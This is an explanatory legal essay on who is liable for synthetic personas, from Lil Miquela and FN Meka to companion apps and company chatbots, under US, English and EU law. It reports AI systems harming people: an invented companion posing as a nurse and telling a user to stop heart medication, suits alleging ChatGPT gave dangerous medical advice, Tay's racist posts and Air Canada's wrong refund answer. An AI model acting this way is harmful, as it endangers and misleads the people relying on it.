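# Who answers for what synthetic personas do: operators, model developers and platforms

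## Who stands behind a synthetic persona, and how the law assigns blame

A synthetic persona is a named character that has a public audience but is not a real person. Software or a hidden team of writers produces its words and images. Examples include virtual influencers on Instagram, airline chatbots, companion characters on apps such as Replika and automated accounts on X. An early ancestor is ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords to scripted replies (Congressional Research Service, *AI Chatbots as Companions*, 2026). ELIZA's developer wrote the rules behind every reply, but many of today's personas run on large language models, which compose sentences that nobody wrote in advance.

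Someone injured by a persona's words has to find a person or company behind the character to hold responsible. By August 2026, one tracker had counted nearly 100 US liability suits against AI developers, according to *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026). Tone wrote the article for FIRE, a free-speech group that thinks most claims over chatbot advice should fail.

### Who chooses the words

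People decide what a classic virtual influencer says and does. Writers invent a name, an age, a city and a backstory, artists or image software supply the face, and the studio collects the fees. In *AI Applications and Liability Issues*, the legal scholar Anna Moraiti wrote that such a character has no scope for autonomous action. She saw this as its main commercial attraction, since a brand need not fear the impulsive remarks a human celebrity might make. Her description is now slightly dated, because a language model may draft the captions and answer direct messages, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining AI influencer*, a trade-press guide. One account can therefore mix sentences that a copywriter approved with sentences that nobody at the studio has read.

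A company's own chatbot usually works from instructions that the company writes once, such as a name, a tone and subjects to avoid. The software gives these to the model before each user's message, and the model composes the reply. Older rules-based bots, which still run phone trees and answer questions about opening hours, can do far less, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they give developers more control over the responses. A company that replaces a rules-based bot with a model gets more fluent replies but can't be certain what the replies will be.

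Some companion apps let customers write their own characters. A Character.AI user types in a name, a description and a "definition", then shares the character with strangers or keeps it private. This raises the question of how much of the later conversation is the user's doing. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the plaintiff alleged that custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data, whatever the user typed.

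An operator, whoever runs the persona, can also connect a model to an account and let it post with nobody checking. Microsoft did something close to this in 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that it switched off within hours because the bot was spreading racist remarks picked up from users. Lawyers have started to treat this independence as the most important feature of AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It defines AI simply as technology that is autonomous. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely an English court is to hold its developer liable for what it does autonomously.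 The developer's liability does not excuse an operator who chose not to check the posts, because carelessness in using AI is also a ground of liability.

### What each party can change

The model developer controls training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. Developers then usually reward the replies that people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both steps shape every persona that runs on the model, though the developer may never hear of most of those personas.

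The operator is closer to any particular harm. It writes the instructions, chooses which documents the model can use, adds filters that block certain replies, decides whether to check users' ages, and can quickly take the character offline. A user who designs a character (the character creator) controls little beyond its name, its description and whether to share it.

Platforms such as Instagram decide how widely to show a post and whether the account stays up. They also offer labels, but these tend to depend on the operator's honesty. As of October 2026, for example, Instagram asks operators to switch on an "AI-generated profile" setting. An advertiser briefs the operator, agrees a fee, and can refuse a script or withdraw. The user asks the questions, sometimes gives a false age, and decides whether to act on an answer.

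One company can fill more than one of the roles of operator, model developer and platform. When the roles belong to different companies, their contracts will mostly settle which of them bears the loss, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). A bystander whom the persona injures is not a party to those contracts.

Which party ought to pay is a different question from which party could have acted. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, make the case for pursuing the model developer. They write about sexual deepfakes, faked images of real people, where the user who made the image is hard to find and rarely has money, and where US law shields the platform. The developer profits from the tool and is best placed to build in safeguards. I̶t̶

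 is an argument that carries over to personas only in part, because a persona with sponsors usually has an operator whom somebody can name and who has income to lose.

Nobody can sue the persona itself. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that can owe duties and own property, can be a party in court, and the UK taskforce rejects any suggestion that an AI system qualifies. In summer 2026, the US federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit similarly treated a person, not the AI agent, as the one "accessing" a computer under the federal hacking law, Mike Masnick reported on Techdirt. The harder task is working out which person.

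Some reformers would go further and give AI systems legal personality. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, raised this option in a 2025 paper because it was concerned that some harms might otherwise have no liable party, which philosophers call a responsibility gap (Legal Cheek, *Should AI be given legal personhood?*, 2025). The paper proposed no reform, and it noted that the state would need some way to punish an AI system that committed a crime (Legal Futures, *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*). For civil claims, Moraiti explains, the attraction is that a system with its own assets could compensate its victims. At present a persona has no assets and its fees go to the operator, so a claimant who won a judgment against the persona alone would collect nothing.

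### The legal routes

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. With personas, this test usually points to the operator. Tom Whittaker, a member of the taskforce's expert group, reports in his summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that English courts would likely hold liable a careless user of AI and the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model would mostly escape liability where a customer used the model in an unforeseeable or poorly tested way.

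American courts have long refused to impose a duty of care on publishers of general information, though a relationship like that of psychiatrist and patient can create one. Litigants often dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned when it was sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

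Product liability focuses on the thing sold rather than the defendant's conduct. The claimant must prove that it was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. The American Law Institute's *Torts Third*, an influential restatement of US law, sorts defects into manufacturing flaws, bad designs and inadequate instructions or warnings. Suits over chatbots mostly concern design and warnings. Claimants sue the company that released the finished app, and sometimes the supplier of a component such as the model.

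Litigants dispute whether a conversation can be a product. Tone relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two foragers needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and Tone argues that chatbot replies are also ideas. Plaintiffs answer that their complaint is about how the company designed the system. English law is less favourable to them because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability only for tangible goods, so a persona that exists only as software probably falls outside it. The Law Commission intends to review that limit.

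Vicarious liability makes an employer pay when an employee wrongs someone in the course of work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The claimant must therefore identify a human wrongdoer first. A studio is vicariously liable if its writer types a libel in the character's voice, but not if a model composes the same libel, because the law recognises no wrongdoer for whom the studio could be liable, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *AI and liability* (2026). Duties that nobody can delegate are an exception of sorts. A hospital, for example, must treat its patients safely, and would probably be liable for harm caused by its AI even if it had taken care in allowing the AI to be used.

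A defamation claimant must generally identify a statement about them that damages their reputation and that the defendant published to someone else. Truth defeats the claim, and US law also requires some degree of fault. The UK taskforce would treat as a publisher anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication. It thinks a company is more likely to qualify if it reviews the output by hand or uses AI to address the public in the course of business. Reading every post therefore makes an operator look more like a publisher, but it may lose several of the usual defences if it reads none.

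Consumer protection law prohibits businesses from misleading customers or treating them unfairly. Regulators bring many of these cases, often without having to prove physical harm, and the cases tend to be against the operator and the advertiser. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising in the United States, revised its guides in 2023 so that an endorser "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution". Rijo explains that this includes entities that do not exist, so payment for recommending a face cream must be disclosed whether the influencer is real or invented.

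Data protection law governs what a company does with personal information, regardless of what the character says. A European regulator has to show, for instance, that the company lacked a lawful basis for using the data, failed to tell users what it was doing, or gave too little protection to children or health information. Regulators usually act against the company that decides why and how to use the data, which in most cases is the operator.

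To secure a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant committed a forbidden act and, for most serious offences, did so with a guilty state of mind. The defendant must therefore be a human being, or a company to which the court can attribute an employee's state of mind. Moraiti doubts how far the corporate analogy applies, since several firms and any number of open-source contributors may each have built part of a system. Prosecutors have an easier case against a user who commits the crime in person or an operator who set up the character to defraud people.

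Two American defences apply to several of these routes. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that another person provided, according to the Congressional Research Service. If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, that person is responsible and Meta is not, to adapt an example from Reason. Whether Section 230 covers text from a company's own model is much less clear, because the statute defines a content provider to include anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information, according to a California Assembly analysis.

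The other defence is the First Amendment, which applies to private lawsuits because a court that awards damages for speech uses state power. According to the National Law Review, the judge in *Garcia* allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output is speech.

### What a ruling proves

A complaint contains only the plaintiff's account and proves nothing. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early. The judge then assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they describe a plausible legal wrong. If the judge denies the motion, the case continues and the plaintiff must still prove those allegations.

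The *Garcia* order of 21 May 2025 shows how one-sided a motion to dismiss is by design. The judge found it plausible that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product, partly because Google employees had raised worries about such systems years earlier. The law professor Eric Goldman pointed out in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider any evidence of what Google did about those worries afterwards. A defendant who loses such a motion also has no automatic right to appeal at once, as FIRE notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In July 2026 Google also failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements, as Claims Journal reported in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The judge let Starbuck's suit continue but did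 not find that Google had defamed anyone. A ruling for Google would have settled more, because it would have established that Starbuck's allegations, even if true, gave him no claim.

A settlement is a contract to end a legal dispute. The defendant often pays but usually admits nothing, and the court does not decide who was at fault. Character.AI has settled, as Stan (2026) reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Companies settle strong claims to avoid a bad precedent and weak ones to avoid legal bills, so a settlement is poor evidence of whether the claim was strong or weak.

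A judgment decides the claim, either after a trial or earlier, as summary judgment, when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a jury. Two days before the *Garcia* order, a Georgia court gave OpenAI summary judgment in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation claim over false statements from ChatGPT. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the court found that the product's warnings would have kept a reasonable reader from taking the output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. The court based these findings on evidence, a stage *Garcia* never reached. Other courts are free to disagree with this one trial court's view of one set of facts.

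### An invented case

Suppose a small studio runs Wren, a companion character with 500,000 followers on a large social network. The studio's instructions describe Wren as a warm former nurse who helps people "heal naturally". The studio rents its language model from a separate developer and takes money from a company that sells herbal tea. Nobody reads Wren's private messages before they go out. A follower who takes heart medication tells Wren he is tired, and Wren advises him to stop the tablets for two weeks and drink the tea. He does so and has a stroke.

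| Route | Party it would reach | Fact that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The studio; the model developer only with difficulty | Whether the studio tested Wren on medical questions, and whether the developer knew customers were building health characters |
| Product liability | The studio, and possibly the developer | Whether the court accepts that Wren is a product, and whether a safer design would have blocked the reply |
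| Vicarious liability | The studio, but only through an employee | Whether a member of staff wrote or approved the message |
| Defamation | Nobody on these facts; the studio, if Wren had also called the man's doctor a fraud | Whether the studio took part in or authorised the statement, and whether a reader would take it as fact |
| Consumer protection | The studio and the tea company | Whether the profile implied real nursing experience, and whether the posts disclosed the payment |
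| Data protection | The studio | What it did with the health details he typed |
| Criminal law | Probably nobody | Whether someone at the studio knew the replies were dangerous and left Wren running |

The negligence claim would be the most contested. The studio would cite the mushroom case and argue that an adult who reads bad advice is free to ignore it. The follower would reply that the persona, unlike an encyclopedia, talked with him for months while posing as a nurse. Tone concedes that a chatbot differs from a book in this respect, and the follower's argument is considerably stronger because the studio wrote the nurse story. The follower's own conduct would also matter, and in England a court could reduce his damages if he knew that stopping the tablets was dangerous.

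The social network seems least likely to be held liable. Because the studio supplied the character, Section 230 would ordinarily protect the network from claims that treat it as the publisher of Wren's messages. That changes if the network also supplied the model, because it would then have helped create the messages. If an anonymous user had designed Wren on a companion app, the follower would probably sue the company behind the app rather than the user.

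Real plaintiffs have brought claims much like this one. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to stop taking the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Judgments in those cases would still leave open the part of Wren's case that concerns how to divide blame between a studio and the developer whose model it rents, because OpenAI both trained the model and runs the chatbot.

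## Lil Miquela and FN Meka: virtual influencers scripted by a studio

Wren's case was awkward because nobody at the studio had written or read the harmful message. The older virtual influencers don't have that problem, because people write their lines and a brand or record label decides whether to associate its name with the character. If it is still hard to decide who is to blame for what these characters say, language models can't be the reason.

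### Lil Miquela

Miquela Sousa, better known as Lil Miquela, is a computer-generated character that the Los Angeles start-up Brud launched in 2016. Two years later *TIME* magazine named it one of the 25 most influential people on the internet, according to JD Supra's *Hey, how do we contract with a virtual influencer?* By 2024 the character, whose official age was 19, had 2.6 million Instagram followers and 276,000 YouTube subscribers, and had made deals with BMW and Calvin Klein, WBUR (2024) reported.

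The marketing professor Yakov Bart told Contreras (2024), in *Is AI killing the social media star?*, that a team of people runs the character. Like Moraiti, Bart says control over the message is one attraction for brands, and he also cites lower cost. A brand that has paid for that control has a weak case for blaming the character when a message goes wrong.

Brud let followers think that Miquela was human until 2018, when the character announced that it was a robot, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Does the FTC's Recent Influencer Guidance Address Robots?*. This was also untrue, since there is no robot, only pictures and the people who make them. Although the announcement didn't disclose who was writing the captions, it did tell followers that no young woman was living the life on display, which is probably what someone weighing a product recommendation most needs to know.

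The Instagram profile has since carried the line "19-year-old Robot living in LA". Bart suspects that accounts advertise their artificiality partly because the novelty helps them stand out, and Contreras distinguishes this motive from disclosing for transparency. A studio that discloses for the novelty has less reason to continue once virtual influencers are ordinary.

The best-documented dispute over Miquela concerned a 30-second Calvin Klein advertisement released in May 2019. In it, the model Bella Hadid and Miquela eye each other and then kiss, while Hadid talks in a voice-over about opening doors and creating new dreams. Many viewers called it "queerbaiting", meaning the use of same-sex attraction to sell things without real commitment to gay people, and pointed out that Hadid identifies as straight. Others found the virtual influencer creepy, according to Ad Age's *Calvin Klein apologizes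 for Bella Hadid kiss with Lil Miquela*. FashionNetwork's *Calvin Klein issues apology after new ad sparks 'queerbaiting' accusations* (2019) reported that some critics thought the kiss disingenuous both because of Hadid's sexuality and because Miquela was artificial.

Calvin Klein apologised on Twitter on 17 May. In its statement, much of which the Washington Blade (2019) printed, the company presented the video as its own idea, saying "we explored the blurred lines between reality and imagination". It said it had wanted to challenge conventional norms in advertising, and acknowledged that casting a heterosexual woman in a same-sex kiss could look like queerbaiting. It did not try to blame Brud. Doing so would have been unconvincing, because the main complaint was about casting and would have been the same if a human actress had played Miquela.

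An advertising regulator probably could have done little about the video. It made no factual claim about the clothes, and advertisements don't usually break consumer law by offending people. Critics could only embarrass the companies involved, and Calvin Klein had far more customers to lose than Brud did.

Later disputes over virtual influencers followed the same pattern. When the clothing chain Pacsun made Miquela an ambassador in 2022, critics told the company that the character perpetuated stereotypes and unrealistic standards of beauty, and that it should have hired a human. In January 2024 the Formula E racing team Mahindra dropped its own AI influencer, "Ava Beyond Reality", after fans made many of the same complaints, Contreras reported. Mahindra could respond quickly and completely because it could shut down its own character. Pacsun could only have ended a contract, and Miquela would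 have continued posting for other brands.

### FN Meka

FN Meka was an animated rapper with about 10 million followers on TikTok. Anthony Martini and Brandon Le, the founders of the company Factory New, created the character, according to Rock the Bells' *Capitol Records "Severs Ties" With Virtual Rapper FN Meka* (2022). In August 2022 Capitol Records, a Universal label, announced that it had signed FN Meka and released the single "Florida Water", which featured the human rapper Gunna.

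Then a clip of the character using a racial slur in a song went viral. The activist group Industry Blackout accused Capitol of tone-deaf leadership, and critics objected that a creative team with no Black members had built a caricature of Black street life. Capitol cancelled the deal on 23 August, less than two weeks after the signing (Malt, 2022, *Capitol drops 'virtual' rapper FN Meka after claims of racism*). *Capitol Records forced to drop its artificial-intelligence-created rapper after just one week* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the cancellation came only days after the first single.

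In a statement to Complex for *Capitol Records cuts ties with AI rapper FN Meka*, Capitol apologised to "the Black community" for signing the project "without asking enough questions about equity and the creative process behind it". This was an unusually specific admission that the label had failed to check the project properly before signing it. Capitol did not say that it had written anything offensive, nor did it blame software.

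Industry Blackout had asked for much more. It wanted FN Meka removed from every platform, and it wanted the money that Capitol and Factory New had spent redirected to charities for Black youth in the arts and to marketing for Capitol's Black artists. Capitol declined to comment on those demands, according to Radio X's *Virtual rapper FN Meka dropped by Capitol Records after backlash* (2022). Capitol could have redirected its own money, but it probably couldn't have taken the character offline, because Factory New had built FN Meka's following long before Capitol got involved.

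A person performed FN Meka's vocals, and the character's makers used AI for lyrics and instrumentals, according to The FADER's *Animated rapper FN Meka dropped from Capitol Records* (2022). TheBlaze's *Capitol Records parts ways with AI-generated rapper FN Meka* reported that the rapper Kyle the Hooligan disputed AI's role in the lyrics. He said that he had written the ones he rapped and that the voice was his own, pitched up. Much of the coverage still treated FN Meka as a machine that had absorbed racist material. The makers had encouraged this, and a 2021 press release called the character an "A.I. powered robot rapper".

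Kyle also said he had been promised equity in the project. TheBlaze inserted Capitol's name in brackets as the party that promised it. That seems doubtful, because FM Hip Hop described a dispute with Factory New, whose founders reportedly stopped answering Kyle once they had what they needed to create the character. These are one side's allegations, and none of this coverage reports a court ruling on them. Kyle also said he was not the vocalist on "Florida Water", the one song that Capitol released. Martini would not name the vocalist to the music site Pitchfork, saying only that "he is not white", according to The FADER (2022).

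Martini left Factory New within days of the cancellation. In his parting statement, he wrote that artists must be at the centre of the creative process and that companies must pay them fairly. The statement distanced him from the project but did not establish what anyone owed Kyle.

The label, the studio and the performer therefore had different things to answer for. Capitol chose to sign and promote the character, and it answered for that choice in public. Factory New designed the character and decided what to release under its name before Capitol was involved. Kyle, if his account is right, supplied a voice and words for some of the earlier songs, and he has the most recognisable legal complaint. If he can prove that a company promised him a share and then withheld it, he has an ordinary contract claim, whether or not the audience thought he was a robot. A listener insulted by the lyrics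 would have struggled to find a claim, because American law gives offensive art wide protection.

The robot story affected who was criticized, because as long as people believed software had produced the lyrics, they had little reason to ask which person had written them and on what terms.

### Whom the audience blames

Calvin Klein and Capitol both apologised for characters that other companies had created. Researchers have begun to test whether audiences generally blame companies in that position. The University of Florida's *Who's Responsible for Brand Success or Failure When the Endorser Isn't Human?* (2023) noted that consumers could hold the virtual influencer, the company behind it and the brand responsible for the same endorsement. *Virtually responsible?* (Liu and Lee, 2024) approached the question through "mind perception", or how far people think something can act on purpose and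 feel. The idea is that people blame whatever seems to have a mind.

*Virtual Influencers in Social Media versus the Metaverse* (Joel-Edgar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) found that consumers saw less of a mind in an AI-powered influencer than in a human one, and so blamed it less when something went wrong. One of the studies asked 255 participants whom they would blame if an influencer's advertisement had led them to buy a faulty product, according to Northeastern Global News. The researchers warned that trust in the brand may suffer as a result, since consumers who do not blame the influencer may blame the brand instead.

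In *When Influencers Are Wrong*, an undergraduate honours thesis at Fordham University, Au (2026) found a lopsided version of this effect. Participants gave the brand about the same credit for a successful product whether a human or an AI influencer had promoted it. When the product failed, they often blamed the brand more if the influencer was AI. A single student thesis is weak evidence, but its findings are in the same direction as those of the larger project.

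Making the character more lifelike may not protect brands from blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports a study in which people who saw an AI system as humanlike blamed it more for moral wrongs. They gave the company a smaller share when they had to divide the blame between the parties, but when they rated each party separately, they blamed the company no less. The smaller share may therefore come from the researchers asking people to divide the blame, not from people blaming the company less.

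Brands also have trouble repairing the damage with another virtual character. In research from 2020, the marketing scholar Veronica Thomas found that consumers tend to see AI influencers as interchangeable, so they take one character's misconduct as typical of all of them. Opinions of the brand improved when a human celebrity replaced the offending character, but not when another AI influencer did. Mahindra's decision to drop Ava altogether therefore looks sensible.

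All of this research measured opinion, and some of it concerned faulty products rather than offensive videos. It helps explain why brands hurry to apologise, but a regulator starts with what the advertisement led people to believe and what each company knew.

### The American endorsement rules

The main text in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), whose revised definition of an endorser covers invented people. While the agency was drafting the change, one commenter asked it to name virtual influencers explicitly. It refused because it wanted the same wording to cover non-existent organisations that give endorsements and people who write fake reviews.

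Under the Guides, an endorsement is an advertising message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser. When Barbie praises a Barbie product, viewers know the toymaker Mattel is talking, so there is no separate endorser and no hidden relationship to disclose. The lawyer Heather Nolan, in *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers*, thinks the FTC's guidance leaves some room for such in-house "spokespersons". She treats Miquela as an endorser, since the character has its own following and promotes other companies' goods. She classifies Lu do Magalu the same way, though Lu is a harder case because a Brazilian retailer, Magazine Luiza, created the character, whose accounts carry product reviews.

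The FTC had a precedent for endorsers who cannot speak for themselves. One of its examples concerns a "dog influencer" with a large following, whose owner receives a year's worth of dog food coupons and a request to feature the brand. Any resulting posts that feature the brand are endorsements. A studio that runs a virtual influencer is in much the same position as the owner, who runs the account and takes the coupons.

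The strictest rule for virtual characters is that if an advertisement represents that an endorser uses a product, the endorser must have been using it at the time. An endorser may also be liable for falsely claiming to have used it. A computer-generated character can't use a skin cream, so a caption such as "this cream saved my winter" is false even if the cream is good. Nolan advises studios not to imply personal experience unless they can put a disclosure right next to the message that makes sense with it. She would also avoid hashtags such as "#girlsworkingout", which suggest that the character has a body.

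A virtual influencer's appearance can mislead consumers, just as a caption can. The FTC gives the example of a website that puts truthful reviews of an acne treatment next to stock photographs of people with nearly perfect skin. This is deceptive because the photographs exaggerate the treatment's results. An artist decides how a virtual influencer's skin looks, so almost any skincare advertisement that uses one has the same problem.

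Both the studio and the brand must make sure the audience knows when a post is paid for. The disclosure has to be hard to miss. A disclosure only on the influencer's profile page does not count, and a platform's built-in label may not be enough if it is small, pale and on screen for five seconds. The line about being a robot in Miquela's profile would therefore not work as disclosure for a sponsored post, because it is on the profile page and does not mention money.

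The Guides contain no general duty to disclose that a character is artificial. Their closest rule requires advertisers who present people as "actual consumers" to use real customers or clearly disclose that the people shown are not. A post in which a virtual influencer models a jacket could therefore comply without disclosing that the influencer is artificial, as long as it disclosed the payment and did not claim that the influencer had bought the jacket. By contrast, India's advertising regulator in 2021 required virtual influencers to tell consumers that they are not dealing with a real human being, according to Nolan.

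The Guides are not law, as JD Supra's *Virtual Influencers 2.0* explains, but they indicate what the FTC might pursue as an unfair or deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The agency would still have to show that a particular post deceived people, so Nolan's claim that creators are now "officially liable" for deceptive statements is a little too strong. A separate FTC rule on fake reviews and testimonials, in effect since October 2024, has more force because it allows civil penalties, including for some AI-generated testimonials, according to Revision Legal's *Virtual influencer FTC compliance guide*.

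### Laws that require a label

New York has gone further than the FTC. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first American state law on what it calls "synthetic performers", and it took effect on 9 June 2026. Advertisements must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer, and the penalty is $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts 'Synthetic Performer' Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), by the law firm Croke Fairchild, points out that the character's presence triggers the duty, even if everything in the advertisement is true.

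According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026), the law defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation, made with generative AI or another software algorithm, that is meant to give the impression of a human performer but is not recognisable as any actual person. This definition excludes chatbots that imitate real celebrities, which fall under other laws. Miquela is a difficult case because the character looks human, which suggests that the law applies, but Brud could reply that a self-declared robot is not meant to pass for a human performer. That argument would be stronger for FN Meka, a cartoonish robot. Its songs would also have been exempt when played without pictures, because the law doesn't cover audio-only advertisements.

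New York's law also exempts advertisements for films, television programmes, video games and other expressive works if the character appears in the advertisement as it does in the work. Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated "Synthetic Performers"* lists these exemptions and notes that the law does not prescribe wording for the disclosure.

A misled shopper probably cannot sue under the New York law. It gives private individuals no express right to do so, so the state attorney general or another state authority would likely enforce it, according to McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*. A single $1,000 penalty would matter little to a successful studio. The Instagram model Aitana Lopez, created by the agency The Clueless, brought in thousands of dollars from brand deals within months of launching. But the total could grow quickly if the state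 counts every post or every version of an advertisement as a separate violation. Reed Smith's *Fake performer, real penalty* notes that nobody yet knows how the state will count. A presidential executive order has also made it unclear whether federal law will override state rules of this kind, according to Hilfer (2026), in *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images*.

China has its own labelling rules, and the European Union's are in Article 50 of its AI Act. Article 50 requires the provider of an AI system to make sure that synthetic images, audio and video carry a mark that software can detect, and requires the "deployer" who uses the system to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. For a virtual influencer, the deployer would usually be the studio, or the brand if it makes the images itself. These duties were due to start in August 2026.

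Whether an invented face is a "deepfake" is debatable. The Act defines the term as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. An advertiser could say that a woman who does not exist resembles no existing person. A regulator could answer that her handbag and the street behind her do exist, and that the picture falsely shows someone carrying that handbag down that street. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the rule better. Even so, Article 50 would not cover a character that artists animate by hand without any AI, whereas New York's phrase "software algorithm" probably would.

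Britain has no such requirement, and advertisers have taken advantage of this. On 21 June 2026 *The Guardian* published an investigation of companies that presented AI-generated people as customers describing real experiences, without telling viewers they were invented, according to PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026). CX Network's *Virtual influencers being used for customer acquisition* reported that the newspaper profiled the photo app Once, the interior design app Maket and the Dubai clothing retailer Ashle.

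The consumer group Which? told the newspaper that 70% of people in its test could not correctly identify all the real and fake videos. One mistake was enough to fail, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical fake fools 70% of viewers. But it does suggest that shoppers can't be left to work out for themselves which customers are real.

The lack of a British labelling rule also leaves only a limited gap, because consumer law already forbids businesses to mislead people. Praise for an app from an invented customer is a false testimonial, whether the customer is played by an actor or generated by a computer. A label would mainly help with advertisements that are hard to challenge under ordinary deception law because the character makes no claim and simply looks like someone the viewer might want to be.

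### When brand, agency and studio each approve a part

If a virtual influencer has no scope for autonomous action, as Moraiti wrote, then scripted personas seem to raise no new question about liability. Somebody wrote the words, and the law has long dealt with people who write misleading advertisements. A post that several companies produced together is a fair test of this claim, because each company can blame the others.

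Suppose a skincare brand supplies the facts about a lotion, and an advertising agency writes the brief and picks a virtual influencer. The studio behind the character writes the caption, "this cured my eczema", and a freelance animator renders a glowing arm. The brand approves the facts, the agency the tone, and the studio the caption, but nobody approves the whole post.

The FTC gives a nearly identical example with a human influencer. She tries a body lotion, believes that it cleared up her eczema and tells her followers that it cures the condition. She is liable because she had no reasonable basis for a general medical claim. The brand is also liable if it cannot support the claim, even if she is not held liable and even though it never told her to make the claim. The agency expects brands to guide their endorsers, monitor them and correct what goes wrong. It rejected a comment that such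 monitoring was unreasonable.

The brand is in a worse position with a virtual influencer. The human influencer sincerely believed that the lotion had helped her, but the brand, the agency and the studio all know that the virtual character has no eczema and that the personal claim is false. Under the Guides, an advertising agency may be liable for its part in an endorsement that it knows or should know is deceptive, and here it could hardly claim not to have known.

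Claims about the lotion itself are different, because the brand and the studio may not have the same information. In another FTC example, a drug company asks a dermatologist to promote an acne treatment. It shows her a sound study but hides a larger, better one in which the treatment failed. The company is liable when she calls the product "clinically proven", but she is not, because she had no reason to know about the hidden study. A studio that relied on a brand's falsified evidence could make the same defence. It could not do so if the study had obvious flaws and the studio had presented its character as a doctor, because the FTC expects someone who speaks as an expert to notice such flaws.

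The animator is probably safe from FTC action, because the FTC said it does not aim to reach businesses that only provide production services, take no part in developing the content and do not know whether the statements are accurate. The same reasoning might help a company that only supplies image software, though the FTC was not discussing AI developers and the comparison is loose.

When approval is split, the brand is still responsible for the whole advertisement, and the others are responsible for what they knew or should have known about their part. The claim that scripted personas raise nothing new holds up well for deception. Vicarious liability also works in the ordinary way, because an employee at the studio wrote the false sentence.

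Crowell & Moring ask whose experience with a product counts, the influencer's or its creators'. If three of the studio's writers used a lotion for a month and liked it, the character's "I love this" would express the writers' real opinion. The Guides were written for endorsers who can use a product, and they do not settle whether the writers' experience would count. A studio can avoid the problem by writing "our team tried it", though this weakens the illusion that the character is a real person.

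New York's law leaves some doubt about who must add the label. The duty falls on a person who deals in a product or service and "produces or creates" an advertisement for it. That clearly covers a brand that makes its own advertisement with an invented model. In the lotion case, the brand sells the lotion, but the studio, which doesn't, created the post. A court would probably treat a brand that commissioned and approved the post as having produced it, since otherwise any advertiser could escape the law by hiring a studio. But the wording leaves room for an argument that doesn't arise when a human influencer promotes the same lotion. Each company also has a reason to assume that the other will add the label, so a sensible contract would name the one responsible.

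FN Meka fits this scheme badly because the harm was not deception. Capitol's statement that it had not asked enough questions sounds like an admission of carelessness, but American law imposes no general duty on a label to investigate an act's racial politics before signing it. The only sanction was public pressure, which fell on the best-known company involved. A departing founder's statement included a sympathetic sentence about Kyle's complaint over equity but did not mention paying Kyle.

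## Air Canada, Tessa and Google: a company's own chatbot

Capitol Records could drop FN Meka and leave the character to its makers. A company can't distance itself in the same way from a chatbot that answers customers on its own website under its own name. But the company may have excuses that Calvin Klein lacked. It can blame the language model if one composed the wrong answer, or the vendor if an outside firm supplied the software.

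### Air Canada's refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, so Moffatt asked the site's support chatbot about them. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the website that ruled out claims after travel.

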